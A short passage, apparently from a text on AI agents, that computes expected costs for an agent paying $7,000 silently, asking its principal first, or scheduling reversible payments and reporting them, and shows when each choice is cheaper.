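Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance the principal wanted to hold back the $7,000, in which case paying it today costs $400. Reading a notice costs $1 of the principal's time, and answering a question or cancelling a payment costs $5. If the payments are wrong, the principal has a 60 per cent chance of noticing and cancelling them in time. Suppose also that, when asked a question, principals miss a wrong correction as often as the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved an unsafe request.

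| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without saying so | 0.1 × $400 | $40.00 |
| Asks with a short description (55% missed) | $5 + 0.1 × 0.55 × $400 | $27.00 |
| Schedules the payments and reports them | $1 + 0.1 × (0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $400) | $17.30 |
| Asks with the best prompt (24.2% missed) | $5 + 0.1 × 0.242 × $400 | $14.68 |

With these numbers, reporting a reversible change is better than asking a poor question but slightly worse than asking a good one. If the agent asks so often that the principal misses more than about 31 per cent of wrong corrections, reporting is better.

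The advantage depends on the chance to cancel. If the payments were instant and final, the notice would arrive too late to prevent anything, and the expected cost would rise to $41, making even the poor question a better choice.
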